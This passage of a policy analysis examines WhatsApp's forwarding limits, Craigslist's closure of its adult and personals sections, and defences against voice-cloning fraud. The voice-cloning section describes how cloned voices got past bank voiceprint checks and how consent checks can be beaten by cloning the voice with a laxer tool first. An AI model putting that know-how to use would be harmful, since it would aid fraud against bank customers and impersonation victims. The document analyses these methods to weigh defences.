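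Counts of the dead vary. *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* (BuzzFeed News) reported at least 16 lynchings and 29 deaths from May 2018 onwards, while *WhatsApp Is Now Letting Users Know When A Message Has Been Forwarded* (Dixit) put the number of people lynched that year at more than 45. On 19 July, the Indian government threatened WhatsApp with legal action (Sturdee, 2018, *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings*). WhatsApp announced its first limits on forwarding the same day.

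The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questioned whether the app was the root of the problem. It pointed out that vigilante violence in India had been rising since 2014, and that mobs had also killed 29 people in attacks related to cow protection. If people were already prepared to attack strangers, slower forwarding might prevent only some of the killings.

### How the limits tightened

Users could originally forward a message to as many as 256 others at once, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp then lowered the limit in stages.

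| Date | How many chats a user could forward a message to at once |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20, or five in India |
| January 2019 | Five everywhere |
| April 2020 | One, if the message had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards |
| May 2022 | One group, if anyone had forwarded the message before |

WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos in India (Fortune, 2018). In August 2019 it began adding a double arrow and the words "forwarded many times" to messages that had passed through a long chain of forwards. The April 2020 limit followed hoaxes about the pandemic, including one that blamed it on 5G networks. MacRumors (2020) reported that people were believed to have burned or vandalised at least 20 phone masts in the UK because of that hoax.

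In 2026, WhatsApp was testing the "forwarded many times" label on status updates, which disappear after 24 hours, according to GREEN-API's *If the status has been forwarded 5 times, you will see this*.

### Counting forwards without reading messages

WhatsApp can apply a stricter limit to long chains of forwards because each message carries a hidden counter. According to WABetaInfo, a site that tracks the app's development, the counter goes up each time someone forwards the message but does not record who wrote or sent it. The count is encrypted with the message. The recipient's app can read it after decryption, label the message and restrict further forwarding, so the company never has to see the message.

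The counter measures the length of a chain of forwards, not the size of the audience. If someone forwards a new video to 200 people one by one and none of them forwards it, every copy has a count of one. Two copies of the same video can also have quite different counts.

The length of a message's forwarding chain is still a fairly useful guide to harm. Liu and colleagues collected about 5.2 million messages from nearly 6,000 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh between October 2023 and June 2024. About 1.5% of the messages had passed through five or more forwards, which put them under the strictest limit. A fact-checker examined a sample of these and labelled 628 as misinformation, hate speech or propaganda and 1,149 as ordinary. Harmful messages made up about 35% of those labelled, probably far more than their share of all messages. But nearly two-thirds of the messages under the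 strictest limit were greetings, news, prayers, advertisements and other ordinary material.

### What WhatsApp's figures leave out

WhatsApp reported in April 2020 that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. About two weeks after introducing the one-chat limit, it said "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

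Both figures come from the company and count all messages, whether true or false. Some of the fall was close to automatic. If people had been sending each highly forwarded message to an average of 3.3 chats and now sent it to one, the number sent would fall by 70% even if nobody became less willing to share rumours. Forwarding had also just surged in the first weeks of the pandemic, so the company may have compared the new figure with an unusually high one.

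WhatsApp could have published better evidence. For six months it limited Indians to five chats and everyone else to 20, which would have allowed a comparison between India and other countries. When it extended the lower limit to everyone, it added a note to its original announcement (WhatsApp, 2018), saying only that the limit had "significantly reduced forwarded messages". When Mozilla later asked how it measured success against disinformation, WhatsApp replied with the 25% and 70% figures. Neither figure measures how many fewer people saw a false rumour or how many fewer were attacked.

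### A simulated rumour

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate the effect independently in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* The team, mostly from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, joined public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics around the 2018 and 2019 elections. Their data covered 5,839 groups in India, 414 in Brazil and 217 in Indonesia. They treated two groups as connected if they shared a member.

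They then simulated a rumour with a model from epidemiology. Each user is "susceptible" before seeing the message, "exposed" after seeing it and "infected" after sharing it. The simulation begins with one infected user, chosen at random, who sends the message to some groups, exposing all their members. At each step, every exposed user has a certain chance of sharing it. The researchers varied that chance to represent more or less contagious messages, and compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups.

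Lower limits slowed the message down. The paper's results section reports a tenfold slowdown, and its conclusion reports a delay of up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256. But with a limit of five and a 10% chance of sharing, a message that held people's interest for 100 steps still reached more than half the users, and one that held it for 150 steps reached nearly all of them. When the researchers matched the steps to the speed at which real images had spread, the message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes in one version of the model. That may be too fast for ordinary rumours, since the Indian groups contained a lot of automated, spam-like posting.

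The structure of the network explains much of this. One forward to a group could reach up to 256 people, and connected groups were only about three links apart on average. The limit also left many people unaffected. Even if every Indian group had been full, members would have belonged to about four of these groups on average, so most could still have forwarded a message to all of the ones they were in.

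*Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), a paper on another way to fight misinformation, is too harsh in calling forwarding limits ineffective because viral content still spreads quickly. Melo and colleagues found that 80% of images circulated for no more than two days, so with a long enough delay, people could lose interest in a rumour before it reaches most of them. Delay also gives the police and local officials more time to respond. However, the simulation covered only public political groups, whereas most WhatsApp conversations are private, and it came before the one-chat limit.

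### Limits of 20, five and one

An example with invented figures helps explain why some messages die out and others don't. Suppose each chat contains ten people who have not seen the message, and 4% of readers forward it to as many chats as the app allows. Each person who forwards it then produces an average of eight new forwarders under a limit of 20, two under a limit of five and 0.4 under a limit of one.

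| Limit | Readers after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chats | 200 | 14,600 | 936,200 |
| Five chats | 50 | 350 | 1,550 |
| One chat | 10 | about 16 | about 16 |

With a limit of five, the message spreads much more slowly but keeps growing, while a limit of one makes it die out soon because each person who forwards it leads, on average, to less than one other person forwarding it.

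WhatsApp's 2020 rule let users forward a message to five chats at first, but to only one after five forwards. Under that rule, the message in the example would reach about 2,080 people in ten rounds, compared with 51,150 if the limit had stayed at five.

A message can keep spreading even under the strictest limit, one chat, if enough readers forward it. If each chat has 10 new readers and 20% of them forward the message, each forwarder produces two more. WhatsApp limits the number of chats, but one chat can be a large group, so the same happens if only 2% of readers forward the message and each chat has 100 new readers. That size is realistic, since the median group in Liu and colleagues' data had 104 members.

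### Copies, clones and other apps

The limits apply to each act of forwarding, so a user can forward the same message repeatedly. People can also copy the text into a new message, or save a video and upload it again, which resets the forwarding count. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users could easily get around the restrictions. Of the duplicated content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times, 59% circulated without the label. Some of those copies may have been deliberate re-uploads, and others may have come through shorter forwarding chains.

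AI makes the limit easier for organised campaigns to evade, because they can generate many versions of a rumour, each with a forward count that starts at zero. But the limit applies equally to deepfakes and genuine videos, so a more convincing fake has no advantage unless it makes people more willing to share it.

Political campaigners had ways around the limits well before generative AI became common. NDTV reported a Reuters finding that marketers and activists used cheap software during India's 2019 election to reach thousands of people at once, despite the five-chat limit. The Wire, an Indian news site, relayed a party insider's account of how the governing Bharatiya Janata Party used its disciplined volunteer network to keep messages spreading after 2018. In the decision rule's terms, the limit stopped a smaller share of the harm from organised campaigns than from casual forwarding.

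There is less evidence that rumours moved to other apps. The Wire's *One-Step Forwards, Two Steps Back*, published before India's 2024 election, reported 400 million active WhatsApp users in the country and several million people who used alternatives such as Telegram, Signal and Facebook Messenger. Most alternatives could not offer a rumour as large an audience, and Messenger had also limited forwarding. But those user numbers do not measure how many rumours moved, and a campaign could easily use several apps at once.

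### What honest users lost

WhatsApp has acknowledged that its limits obstruct harmless messages. How much this matters depends on what people forward. In Garimella and colleagues' Colombian sample, 10.5% of widely forwarded messages were misinformation. About 22% contained regional information such as road closures, accidents and missing persons, and 23% were advertisements, including job postings and scholarships. In the Indian sample, 26% were misinformation and 8.5% were regional information. These samples were small and unrepresentative (the Indian volunteers were 31 Hindu men from one village), but they suggest that a single worldwide limit obstructs more useful material in some countries than in others.

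The limit inconveniences most people only slightly, because they can still forward a useful message to one chat after another. The delay matters more for warnings about a flood or a blocked road, which the limit slows just as it slows rumours. Since WhatsApp had no good way to detect false content, the main alternative was to do nothing. Because the burden on each user is so small, the limits would probably be worthwhile if they prevented even a few killings a year, although the published figures do not establish that they did.

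Mozilla wanted WhatsApp to go further and ask users to pause before forwarding during elections. WhatsApp refused, partly because this would affect even more messages that were harmless and partly because it would be difficult to change the app for only some users. The second reason is not very convincing, because the company had already given India its own limit in 2018.

### An experiment with photos and videos

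The closest thing to a causal test concerns a different restriction, turning off automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio. In the three weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers randomly assigned some of more than 700 WhatsApp users to do this. *Reducing Exposure To Misinformation*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that exposure to false news fell by 0.38 standard deviations, and exposure to true news fell by considerably less.

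Overall, the change affected neither political polarisation nor whether people believed false stories. People who received political content several times a day became better at recognising false rumours, while those who rarely received it became worse. Making WhatsApp content harder to reach can therefore reduce how much misinformation people see without making them less likely to believe it. The experiment did not test forwarding limits or measure violence. A frightening rumour about kidnappers may work quite differently from election news, and a mob can form when only a few people in one village have seen the message.

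## Craigslist: the closed adult and personals sections

WhatsApp slowed forwarding without removing it, but Craigslist, an American classified ads website, has twice closed a whole section because some people used it to sell sex. In 2010 it shut its adult services section, and in 2018 it shut all its US personal ads, including those from people who only wanted a date. Much of the advertising moved to other sites after each closure, and after the second, police found it harder to get evidence. It is still unclear whether the closures made anyone safer.

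Prostitution is illegal in almost all of the United States. Sex trafficking, a much more serious crime, means making an adult sell sex through force, fraud or coercion, or selling sex with anyone under 18. The case for closure depends heavily on whether all prostitution counts as misuse or only trafficking does. If all prostitution counts, closing a section full of prostitution ads does almost no harm to legitimate users. If only trafficking counts, closure also affects adults who sell sex by choice, some of whom say that advertising online keeps them safer.

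### Lawyers who read every ad

Craigslist introduced an "erotic services" section in 2002 and gradually extended it to more cities. According to *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2017), prostitutes placed almost all the ads.

In 2008 Craigslist agreed to tighter controls with more than 40 state and territorial attorneys general and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Their *Joint Statement* describes a mixture of detection and partial removal. Software screened ads before they appeared, and the site deleted any ad that enough users flagged. Advertisers had to give a working phone number, which Craigslist could block if they broke the rules. They would soon also have to pay a fee by credit card, which would discourage some of them and let the police request the cardholder's name.

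From May 2009, a lawyer reviewed each adult ad before it appeared. The lawyers rejected more than 700,000 ads in a year, according to a blog post by Craigslist's chief executive that eWeek's *Craigslist 'Censorship' Sparks Free Speech Debate* describes. That figure doesn't show what share of illegal ads the lawyers caught, because nobody knows how many they approved. Advertisers also used code. A guest on PBS described a typical ad that asked for "150 red roses per hour".

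Perfectly decoding terms such as "roses," a code word for dollars, would have identified ads for prostitution but not which of them involved trafficking. Justice Department officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that ads rarely if ever indicate trafficking (*Sex Trafficking*, 2021). A woman working under threat and a woman working by choice could have placed identical ads. CNET concluded that the only sure way to delete trafficking ads was to delete all sex ads.

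### The first closure

Seventeen state attorneys general demanded in August 2010 that Craigslist remove its adult section because the site's screening did not work well enough (Associated Press, *State AGs*, 2010). Craigslist closed the section on 3 September and put the word "censored" over the link. Ross argues in a law review article that the attorneys general had threatened to prosecute the company and that this violated its right to free speech.

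The attorneys general had good reasons to single out Craigslist. According to testimony at a congressional hearing that month, its adult ads drew three times as many responses as those on other sites (Los Angeles Times, *Craigslist says it won't resume adult services advertising*, 2010). If so, closing the section could reduce a trafficker's income even if every ad reappeared elsewhere. Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's attorney general, also argued on moral grounds that Craigslist should "put people above profit" and set an example for the industry (Bailey, 2010). On that view, a company should not take money for ads that may be selling children, even if a competitor will.

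Craigslist's representatives told the hearing that advertisers would go to other sites and that the closure "may be a step backward", according to Fox News. The company's lawyer testified that the police were losing a "highly responsive partner", as quoted by Free the Slaves (2010). Craigslist had an interest in making these claims, but its prediction about advertisers was right. Reason's *Wait—There Are Other Sites Selling Sex?* (2010) reported that two firms that measure web traffic recorded a sharp rise in visits to a rival, Backpage, that same month.

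Backpage became the market leader, with annual revenue of $135 million by 2015, according to *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022). The paper also cites a 2017 Senate investigation, which found that Backpage had knowingly hosted ads for trafficking victims, including ads that described the person for sale as a "little girl" or "school girl". Craigslist's first closure had therefore helped move the trade from a company that paid lawyers to reject ads to one that accepted ads like these.

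Some of the trade also stayed on Craigslist. Zeng and colleagues note that after the adult section closed, the personals contained nearly all the site's ads for commercial sex. People looking for a date now shared a section with advertisers from the closed adult section.

### FOSTA and the end of the personals

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act had long protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. On 21 March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed that protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. It also made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributes to sex trafficking.

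Craigslist closed its US personals two days later. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), it said that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not take the risk. Gizmodo pointed out that even the platonic section was gone.

Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law, so they didn't need FOSTA to act against the site that most of the law's supporters had in mind. Federal prosecutors have mostly used older laws against racketeering and money laundering in such cases.

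The personals had let ordinary users place short local ads for romance, casual sex or company. Dating apps were common by 2018 and many of these users could turn to them, so they probably lost only part of what the personals had offered. The loss was larger for people who disliked apps or did not want to attach a profile and photographs to an unusual request.

### Why liability can close a whole section

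The decision rule compares harm to victims with value to users. A company that fears prosecution makes a narrower comparison, between what a section earns and the likely legal cost of the misuse the company fails to detect.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a personals section earns $100,000 a month after screening costs. The screeners catch 99% of 10,000 illegal ads a month and miss 100. Each missed ad has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a case that costs the company $50 million. The expected legal cost is then $500,000 a month, so the company closes the section. Keeping it open would be worthwhile only if the screeners missed fewer than 20 ads a month, which means recall above 99.8%.

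Unlike the decision rule, this calculation leaves out displacement and most of the value to users. An illegal ad that moves to a competitor still harms its victim, but it no longer creates any legal risk for the company that removed it. A free ad may matter a great deal to the person who posts it but earn the site nothing. A company can therefore gain from closing a section even when users lose far more than victims gain.

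Criminal penalties make the legal risk of keeping a section open harder to accept, because a company can't budget for a manager's ten years in prison as it would for a fine. Craigslist also had jobs, housing and furniture ads to protect. According to KQED, it said keeping the personals would put all its other services at risk.

Liability can even discourage screening, because a company that reviews its ads creates a record of what it knew. GAO notes that an indictment of Backpage's controllers repeatedly discusses the site's ad moderators. Prosecutors were accusing Backpage of helping the trade, so honest moderators may have had little to fear. But a cautious lawyer at another company might still have advised against running personals at all, rather than running them and keeping a record of suspicious ads.

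In hindsight, the criminal risk to Craigslist looks small. FOSTA's new offence requires intent, and by March 2021 the Justice Department had brought only one case under its aggravated provision, against the owner of cityxguide.com. In an earlier case under the basic provision, the judge acquitted the defendant of that charge. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older laws worked well. But Craigslist could not have known this in March 2018, and it also faced possible private lawsuits and state prosecutions. Congress could have reduced the pressure to close the personals section by protecting companies that met a defined screening standard.

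### Where the advertising went in 2018

Zeng and colleagues obtained daily counts of sex ads on 14 popular sites, including Backpage and the Craigslist personals, from November 2017 to October 2018. The total fell sharply when those two closed but returned to nearly its old level within six months.

A comparison of 153 cities tested whether the closures had caused the growth on other sites. Some cities had relied on Backpage and Craigslist much more than others. Ads on the remaining sites grew most in the cities that had lost the most ads, as expected if advertisers were moving. By the seventh month, each ad lost from the two closed sites had led to 0.73 new ads elsewhere. The average over the whole period after the closures was about 0.4, because the move took time. More than 75% of the increase went to sites outside the United States.

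Moving to another site was easy. Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" jumped in late April 2018, and the replacement sites looked and worked much like the old ones. Some sites also moved abroad. For instance, doublelist.com changed its registration from an American address to one in Paris in March 2018.

The 0.73 figure measures ads, not displaced harm. Some of the new ads were probably fake, since GAO relays reports that spam and scams increased on advertising sites after Backpage closed, perhaps because the new operators could not attract or afford staff to screen ads. One person may also have advertised on several small sites instead of one large one. Both would make 0.73 too high. But buyers and sellers also moved to review forums, "sugar dating" sites and social media, many of which the ad counts would have missed.

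### The evidence that investigators lost

Backpage had been useful to the police as well as to traffickers. The FBI wrote in a 2019 document that its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had decreased significantly since Backpage was seized. FBI officials told GAO that investigators knew the site well and that it generally answered legal requests. Foreign sites may ignore such requests, and asking another government for help can take months or years. On social media, investigators faced other problems, including encrypted messages, false identities and posts that soon disappeared.

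This supports what Craigslist's lawyer had told Congress in 2010, and it comes from an agency with no reason to defend Backpage. It is still the agency's judgement and doesn't include a count of victims the police failed to find. GAO also could not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the seizure, because the two came five days apart.

Prosecution counts cannot settle the matter either. New federal trafficking cases had been falling since 2015, largely because the Justice Department was bringing fewer of them. Among the federal cases active in 2019 where researchers could identify the main method of finding buyers, defendants had used the internet in 84%, so the trade was still online.

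In the decision rule, displacement (d) measures harm rather than the number of ads, so losing evidence raises it. If 73% of trafficking ads reappear and each does 40% more harm because the police take longer to find the victim, the harm that returns is 0.73 × 1.4, or about 102% of what the closure removed. The 40% is invented, but the example shows how a closure could do more harm than good even when about a quarter of the ads never come back.

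### Did online ads make women safer?

Before FOSTA passed, people who sell sex warned that losing these sites would make them more vulnerable, a journalist recalled in The New Republic. They argued that advertising online let them work indoors and check clients in advance, which people working on the street can rarely do. The best-known attempt to test this is the study by Cunningham and colleagues.

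Craigslist opened its erotic section in different cities at different times, without announcing it. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp found the opening dates in archived copies of the site and compared trends in killings of women between cities that had the section and cities that did not yet have it. Their 2017 draft estimated that killings of women fell by 17.4% from about ten months after an opening. Killings of men did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that crime was simply falling faster in the cities that got the section. The final version, *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (2024), puts the fall in killings of women at 12% to 18% and also finds a 7% to 9% fall in reported rapes.

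These effects are surprisingly large. The draft cites an estimate that clients' killings of prostitutes make up 2.7% of all killings of women. If that were correct, preventing every one of them would have reduced the total by only 2.7%. Cunningham and colleagues consider 2.7% too low because the police often fail to record that a victim sold sex. But for their final estimate to be right, the true share would have to be more than four times as high, unless the section also protected many other women.

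The draft's result also depended on the statistical method. Two alternative versions of the model gave falls of only 1.3% and 1.1%. Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?*, note that a 2019 draft reduced the estimate to 10%. They also object that the study has no reliable data on killings of prostitutes, ignores other violence against them, and does not account for other reasons why fewer women were being killed. The last objection is weakened by the fact that a nationwide fall would have affected cities with and without the section alike. They also complained that no journal had reviewed the work, but one has since done so.

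The draft also casts doubt on the popular explanation that women were safer because they screened clients more. Cunningham and colleagues searched clients' reviews of prostitutes for words such as "reference" and "screen", and found no sign that women checked clients more often after the section opened. They think moving indoors and seeing regular clients are better explanations. *Negotiated Safety?*, a follow-up study, found that Backpage was also associated with fewer killings of women.

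Closing two sites in 2018 need not have cost lives, even if opening the first large site saved them, because many other sites were available by then. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the closures cost lives, using the same comparison of cities that they had used for ads. The ranges in the table are rough calculations from their standard errors.

| Outcome after the 2018 closures | Estimated change | Rough 95% range |
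|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −25% to +41% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Killings of women | −1.6% | −19% to +26% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Zeng and colleagues describe the results as precise and conclude that the closures had no effect, but that is too strong for killings and trafficking. The range for killings of women includes a rise of about 14% to 22%, which would reverse the whole benefit that Cunningham and colleagues found. The range for trafficking includes a fall of a quarter, which many people would consider worth the loss of the personals. The trafficking figures also count only reported cases, and reports could fall simply because investigators had lost a source of evidence.

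There is one hint that the 2018 measures hindered traffickers. On two escort review sites, prices for the youngest group of providers rose by 7% to 17% relative to those for older providers, which could mean that minors had become harder to sell. It could also mean that sellers were charging more because they faced a greater risk of arrest, though that risk might also deter some of them.

### Closing more sites

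Supporters of closure can reply that the authorities shut too few sites. *The Challenges of Illicit Ad Sites* (2022), which argues for further action, acknowledges that some sites had moved abroad. It describes a campaign to stop Google from including such sites in its search results.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that internet providers could block foreign sites, as they already do in some countries to fight piracy. Research on piracy gives this idea some support. Closing one or two large pirate sites mostly sent people to others, but disrupting many at once led some people to pay for films and music. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that traffickers and their customers might not react the same way. If online advertising protects some women, blocking most of it would put them at greater risk than closing two sites did.

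Blocking would do little about social media and ordinary dating apps, which traffickers were already using more often by 2020. So many people use these services for legitimate reasons that shutting them down is unrealistic, and the companies that run them have to look for traffickers among their users.

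## Voice cloning: withheld generators and retired voice passwords

People who want to clone a voice can switch software as easily as Craigslist's advertisers moved to other websites. When OpenAI decided in 2024 not to release its voice-cloning model widely, other companies were already selling similar tools. Banks and public agencies can instead stop accepting voices as passwords, so that a clone can't be used as one no matter who made it. But many large institutions still accept voice passwords in 2026, and dropping them would not protect people from calls that imitate a relative's voice.

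### How a short recording becomes a voice

Voice cloning means generating speech that sounds like a particular person. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company's Voice Engine model does this. The model trains on recordings paired with transcripts and learns to predict the sounds a speaker would make when reading a given text. To copy a new speaker, it needs only a 15-second sample and its transcript. It starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until what remains is close to how that person would say the new text.

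A voice-cloning model can copy a new person's voice from a short sample, without retraining, because it has already learned how voices, accents and speaking styles vary. Anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably published enough speech to copy.

### Deceiving a person or a machine

Phone impersonation is an old crime, but an executive at Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, told Axios (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025) that its pace and the believability of the voices had fundamentally changed. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who got a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance. The caller said a relative was in hospital and needed money, and within an hour the man had sent Rs 95,990 (roughly $1,000).

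Companies lose far more. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that fraudsters took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. They used a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp message, according to TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*.

The best-known political case is a robocall from 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters heard a copy of President Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that he used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, and spent about a dollar.

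Nobody knows how common such calls are. Seth notes that India has no separate national figure for voice-cloning fraud. Victims often have no recording, so it can be hard to tell a cloned voice from a skilled mimic on a poor phone line.

A clone can also deceive the software at banks and agencies that let callers identify themselves by voice. The caller speaks a phrase such as "my voice is my password", and the software compares the speech with a voiceprint, a stored set of measurements of the customer's voice. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported that he had used a clone to get into his own Lloyds Bank account. According to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*, he uploaded five minutes of his speech to a free ElevenLabs service and, after some adjustments, could see his balances and recent transactions.

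A defender could remove either the attacker's tool or the feature being attacked. A company removes the tool by withholding its voice generator, and if every company could do this, it would protect both the man in Kolkata and the bank's phone line. A bank can instead remove the feature by retiring voice passwords, which protects only the phone line but works against every voice generator.

### Withholding the attacker's tool

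OpenAI had built Voice Engine by late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's preset voices, which came from professional actors. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company said it would preview custom voices with a few partners "but not widely release" them, citing the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. This removed the capability only partially, because the public could use the generator but could not choose whose voice it copied.

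By October 2026, OpenAI had opened the feature to some customers. OpenAI tells developers that only "eligible customers" can clone a voice from a recording, and that each organisation can make at most 20 such voices. The speaker must also read a set consent statement aloud, and their voice must match the sample. Any developer can create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person's voice.

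ElevenLabs restricted its tool much less. In early 2023, after people had used the tool to fake celebrities reading out abuse, the company limited cloning to paying customers. Like Craigslist's card fee, this could deter some abusers and help identify others, but it did not prevent the Biden call. ElevenLabs still sells cloning to the public, and in March 2025 it still asked customers only to tick a box saying they had permission.

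#### Six companies' consent checks

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice cloning companies. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami described what each company required.

| Company | Proof of consent | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
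| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box | No obstacle |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

Descript's consent check resembles the one OpenAI now uses, and both have the same weakness. An attacker can clone the victim's voice with a tool from a company with laxer checks, have the clone read the consent sentence, and submit that recording to Descript or OpenAI. How well a consent check works therefore depends partly on how strict other companies are.

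Pressure on the careless companies has continued. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America published a complaint against Speechify. The group's summary, *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026), urges consumers to ask their state attorneys general to investigate.

#### Why one company's restraint does little

Attackers lost almost nothing when OpenAI withheld Voice Engine. A year earlier, Cox had used a competitor's product to get into his own bank account. Displacement (d) in the decision rule was probably close to 1, so a restriction that stopped all abuse of Voice Engine would still have prevented very little harm.

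Even if every commercial provider acted, people could still download voice generators and run them on their own computers, with no company to ask for consent or close an account. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged that open-source software complicates matters but thought it worthwhile to press American companies to do better, according to Claburn in The Register.

Gedye's argument is reasonable for casual abusers, who may not bother to install anything, but weaker for organised fraud. A gang that can take €95 million from a bank can easily set up its own software, so stricter consent checks would probably stop more pranks than large thefts.

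OpenAI's decision may have had other benefits. The company avoided supplying fraudsters with a better or cheaper product, and it used the preview to warn policymakers and banks. Nobody has published a count of prevented scams, and such a count would not measure either benefit.

### What the robocall ruling changed

On 8 February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to restrict how callers use cloned voices by ruling that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, callers therefore need the recipient's consent before using such a voice in a robocall.

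The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden call, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC brought both cases under rules about false or unverified caller ID, so it did not need its new ruling. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025, and he said he would not pay the fine.

In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices. The legal basis for the original ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided, in a case about unwanted faxes, that federal trial courts need not accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 act. A company sued over an AI robocall can now argue that the FCC misread the act.

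The ruling matters most for political campaigns and telemarketers, which can be traced and have money to lose. Someone who imitates a grandchild to steal money is already committing fraud and has little reason to worry about consent rules.

### Who has retired voice passwords?

OpenAI urged banks in March 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025 that he was terrified that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*.

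Even so, it is hard to find a large bank or public agency that has publicly dropped voice passwords because of cloning. The clearest withdrawals come from suppliers. Amazon planned to end its voice authentication service for call centres on 20 May 2026, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. But Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon pointed customers to another voice authentication supplier, and quotes a consultant who blamed the withdrawal on Amazon's poor handling of the product.

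Google had left the voice biometrics market too. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* attributed this to a small market, high costs and privacy law. Microsoft had been retreating as well, but its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) later announced a new voice authentication feature for call centres, available from 15 September 2026.

#### Institutions that kept them

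Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has extended its voice identification system. Its *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) scheduled five phone lines, including those for child benefit and national insurance, to begin enrolling callers between July and November 2025. HMRC expected better security, less fraud and shorter calls. Its *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* told callers in February 2025 that voiceprints "cannot be replicated or stolen". Fidelity, an American investment company, also tells customers that nobody can duplicate their voiceprints. These assurances don't rule out fraud, because a fraudster can use speech that matches a voiceprint without having the voiceprint itself.

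Lloyds, whose system Cox had beaten, still offered the service in July 2026, as did Santander's British bank. In Australia, a Guardian report in 2023 raised doubts about the voiceprints used by the welfare agency, Services Australia. The agency's head called them "highly secure" and said it made additional checks when something looked unusual, according to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*. More than 3.8 million people were using them. New Zealand's tax office, Inland Revenue, requires a voiceprint for some of its automated services, according to its page *Verifying your identity*.

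Other banks have made the voice only one of several checks. In KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login*, Wells Fargo said that a customer's voice alone never opens an account. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks rethinking how far they could rely on voices and other biometrics.

A good argument for keeping some kind of voice check is that it can still catch the many impostors who have stolen a customer's personal details but make no attempt to copy the voice. HSBC UK (2021) said that its system had identified over 43,000 fraudulent calls since its introduction.

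#### A password or an additional check

The value of a voice check therefore depends on how a bank combines it with other checks. In an invented example, an attacker has a 60% chance of passing the voice check with a clone and an independent 30% chance of answering the security questions.

| How the bank identifies callers | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| Voice or, if that fails, questions | 72% |
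| Questions only | 30% |
| Voice and questions | 18% |

Accepting either a voice match or correct answers to security questions is the weakest arrangement because the attacker gets two attempts. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* describes this arrangement, saying that staff can ask security questions when a caller's voice doesn't match. A careful bank would make the questions harder after a failed match. Retiring the voice password removes one of the attacker's two routes. Requiring both checks is safer still, but it locks out every honest customer who fails either one.

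Retiring voice passwords does not stop criminals from stealing answers to security questions. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that fallback methods such as PINs and security questions have the weaknesses that voice systems were supposed to remove. Some attackers will move to these methods, but displacement should be much lower than when one voice generator is withheld, because a criminal who can no longer use a cloned voice has to obtain a PIN or security answers rather than just switch to another generator.

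### Can a detector hear the difference?

The alternative to both kinds of removal is to keep voice passwords and look for synthetic speech. Schwab, an American brokerage, does this and says deepfakes are "no match for sophisticated technology", but independent tests give mixed results.

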